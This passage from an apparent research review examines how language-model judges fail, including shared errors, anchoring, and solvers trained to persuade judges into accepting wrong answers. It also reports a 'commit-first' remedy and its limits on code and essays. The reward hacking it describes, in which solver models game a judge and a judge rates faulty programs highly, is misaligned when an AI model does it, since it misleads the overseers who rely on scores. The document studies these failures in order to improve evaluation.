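independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of people 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have done so 99.99% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so factual questions might give a different figure.

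Judges also share errors on open-ended work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, grade with rubrics. The language models also made nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each give an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve an 8, or all three may have overrated an essay that deserves a 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general and conclude that detecting such an error takes outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Panels still have some value, because averaging cancels errors the judges don't share. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to pick the best of a solver's answers to GSM8K problems, panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage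 points more often than single judges did.

Judges from another family also help when nobody is training a solver against them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking another family's answers brought larger gains than checking one's own. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A judge from another family is therefore a reasonable default, but it gives limited protection once a solver is trained to produce answers that the judge will accept. When Zhou trained a Qwen solver against a Llama judge, the gap between the judge and the truth was still 0.40.

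### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject an answer when uncertain, did not help much. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, and to accept the solver's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the solver's answer was visible to the judge throughout.

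That sample had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. A larger test supports the result, though. Zhou had the judge solve all 1,319 problems without seeing the solver's answers. It accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones, both before and after the solver had trained to persuade it.

The reason is simple. When the solver's answer is wrong, a matching answer from the judge must be wrong too. The judge can therefore accept a wrong answer only on problems that it gets wrong itself:

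false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. The actual rate was lower because the judge and the solver usually made different mistakes. If the solver's answer influences the judge's, the judge may be less accurate, which would raise the limit, so the judge has to commit to an answer independently.

Zhou attributes the judge's earlier failures to anchoring, in which seeing the solver's answer pulls the judge toward it. The 71.9% rate is far above 7%, the most an independent solver could reach. But this comparison assumes that the judge could have solved 93% of the problems under its scoring conditions. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems blind could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. If the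 scoring judge could solve only as many problems as the solver did with its reasoning suppressed, the limit would be 70 to 80%, close to the measured rate. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving the judge more room to reason. The same restriction may explain some of the larger judges' failures.

The remedy also worked as a training reward. When the solver was rewarded for matching the answer of a judge that had solved the problem blind, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward also prevented inflation in all three Gemma runs in which Zhou tried it. It kept the judge reliable, but the solver's accuracy stayed flat. Rentschler and Roberts found another remedy, which relies on outside information. When they showed the judge the true answer on 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly instead of collapsing.

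### The judge's mistakes become the answer key

A judge that answers first supplies a pseudo-label, much like R-Zero's majority vote, and the method fails when that label is wrong. Zhou showed this on programming problems without training the solver. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the same model judged its own programs, the pass rate of the selected programs was 59 points higher than their true success rate. Asking it to commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, which is better at programming, the same change narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

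Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote 96 programs for each task over 12 rounds, and each round built on the programs with the best scores. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests then showed how many highly rated programs were wrong.

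| Task | Wrong programs rated highly, ordinary judge | Wrong programs rated highly, judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

Each cell gives the results of two runs. In the first task, the winning program wrongly merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. The problem disappeared when the judge wrote its own solution first. In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and in one run the programs ended up exactly as accurate as that solution.

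Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve some of the tasks beforehand and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three such attempts, so the remedy could easily have failed there as well. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it all three times, and when Haiku was the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs were wrong but highly rated. A judge's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe on a particular task. The study covers only four tasks, and two were too easy to show whether wrong programs could fool the judge. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

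Few developers seem to use the remedy by default. Gozel examined 24 judge configurations that come with popular evaluation software, and none required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the other model's answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

### When there is no single answer to match

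Like R-Zero's vote, this remedy doesn't work for essays, because two good ones rarely match. A judge that wrote its own essay first might penalise another for making a different but equally good argument. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports some evidence of this with summaries. A judge shown one good summary marked more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was within the noise under one of two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer but does harm when it is one of many.

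Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work. SCOPE's judge already writes its rubric before it sees any answer, so a persuasive essay can't change the criteria, though it can still convince the judge that it meets them. If the rubric requires the cause of a shipwreck but doesn't name it, a confident but false explanation could pass.
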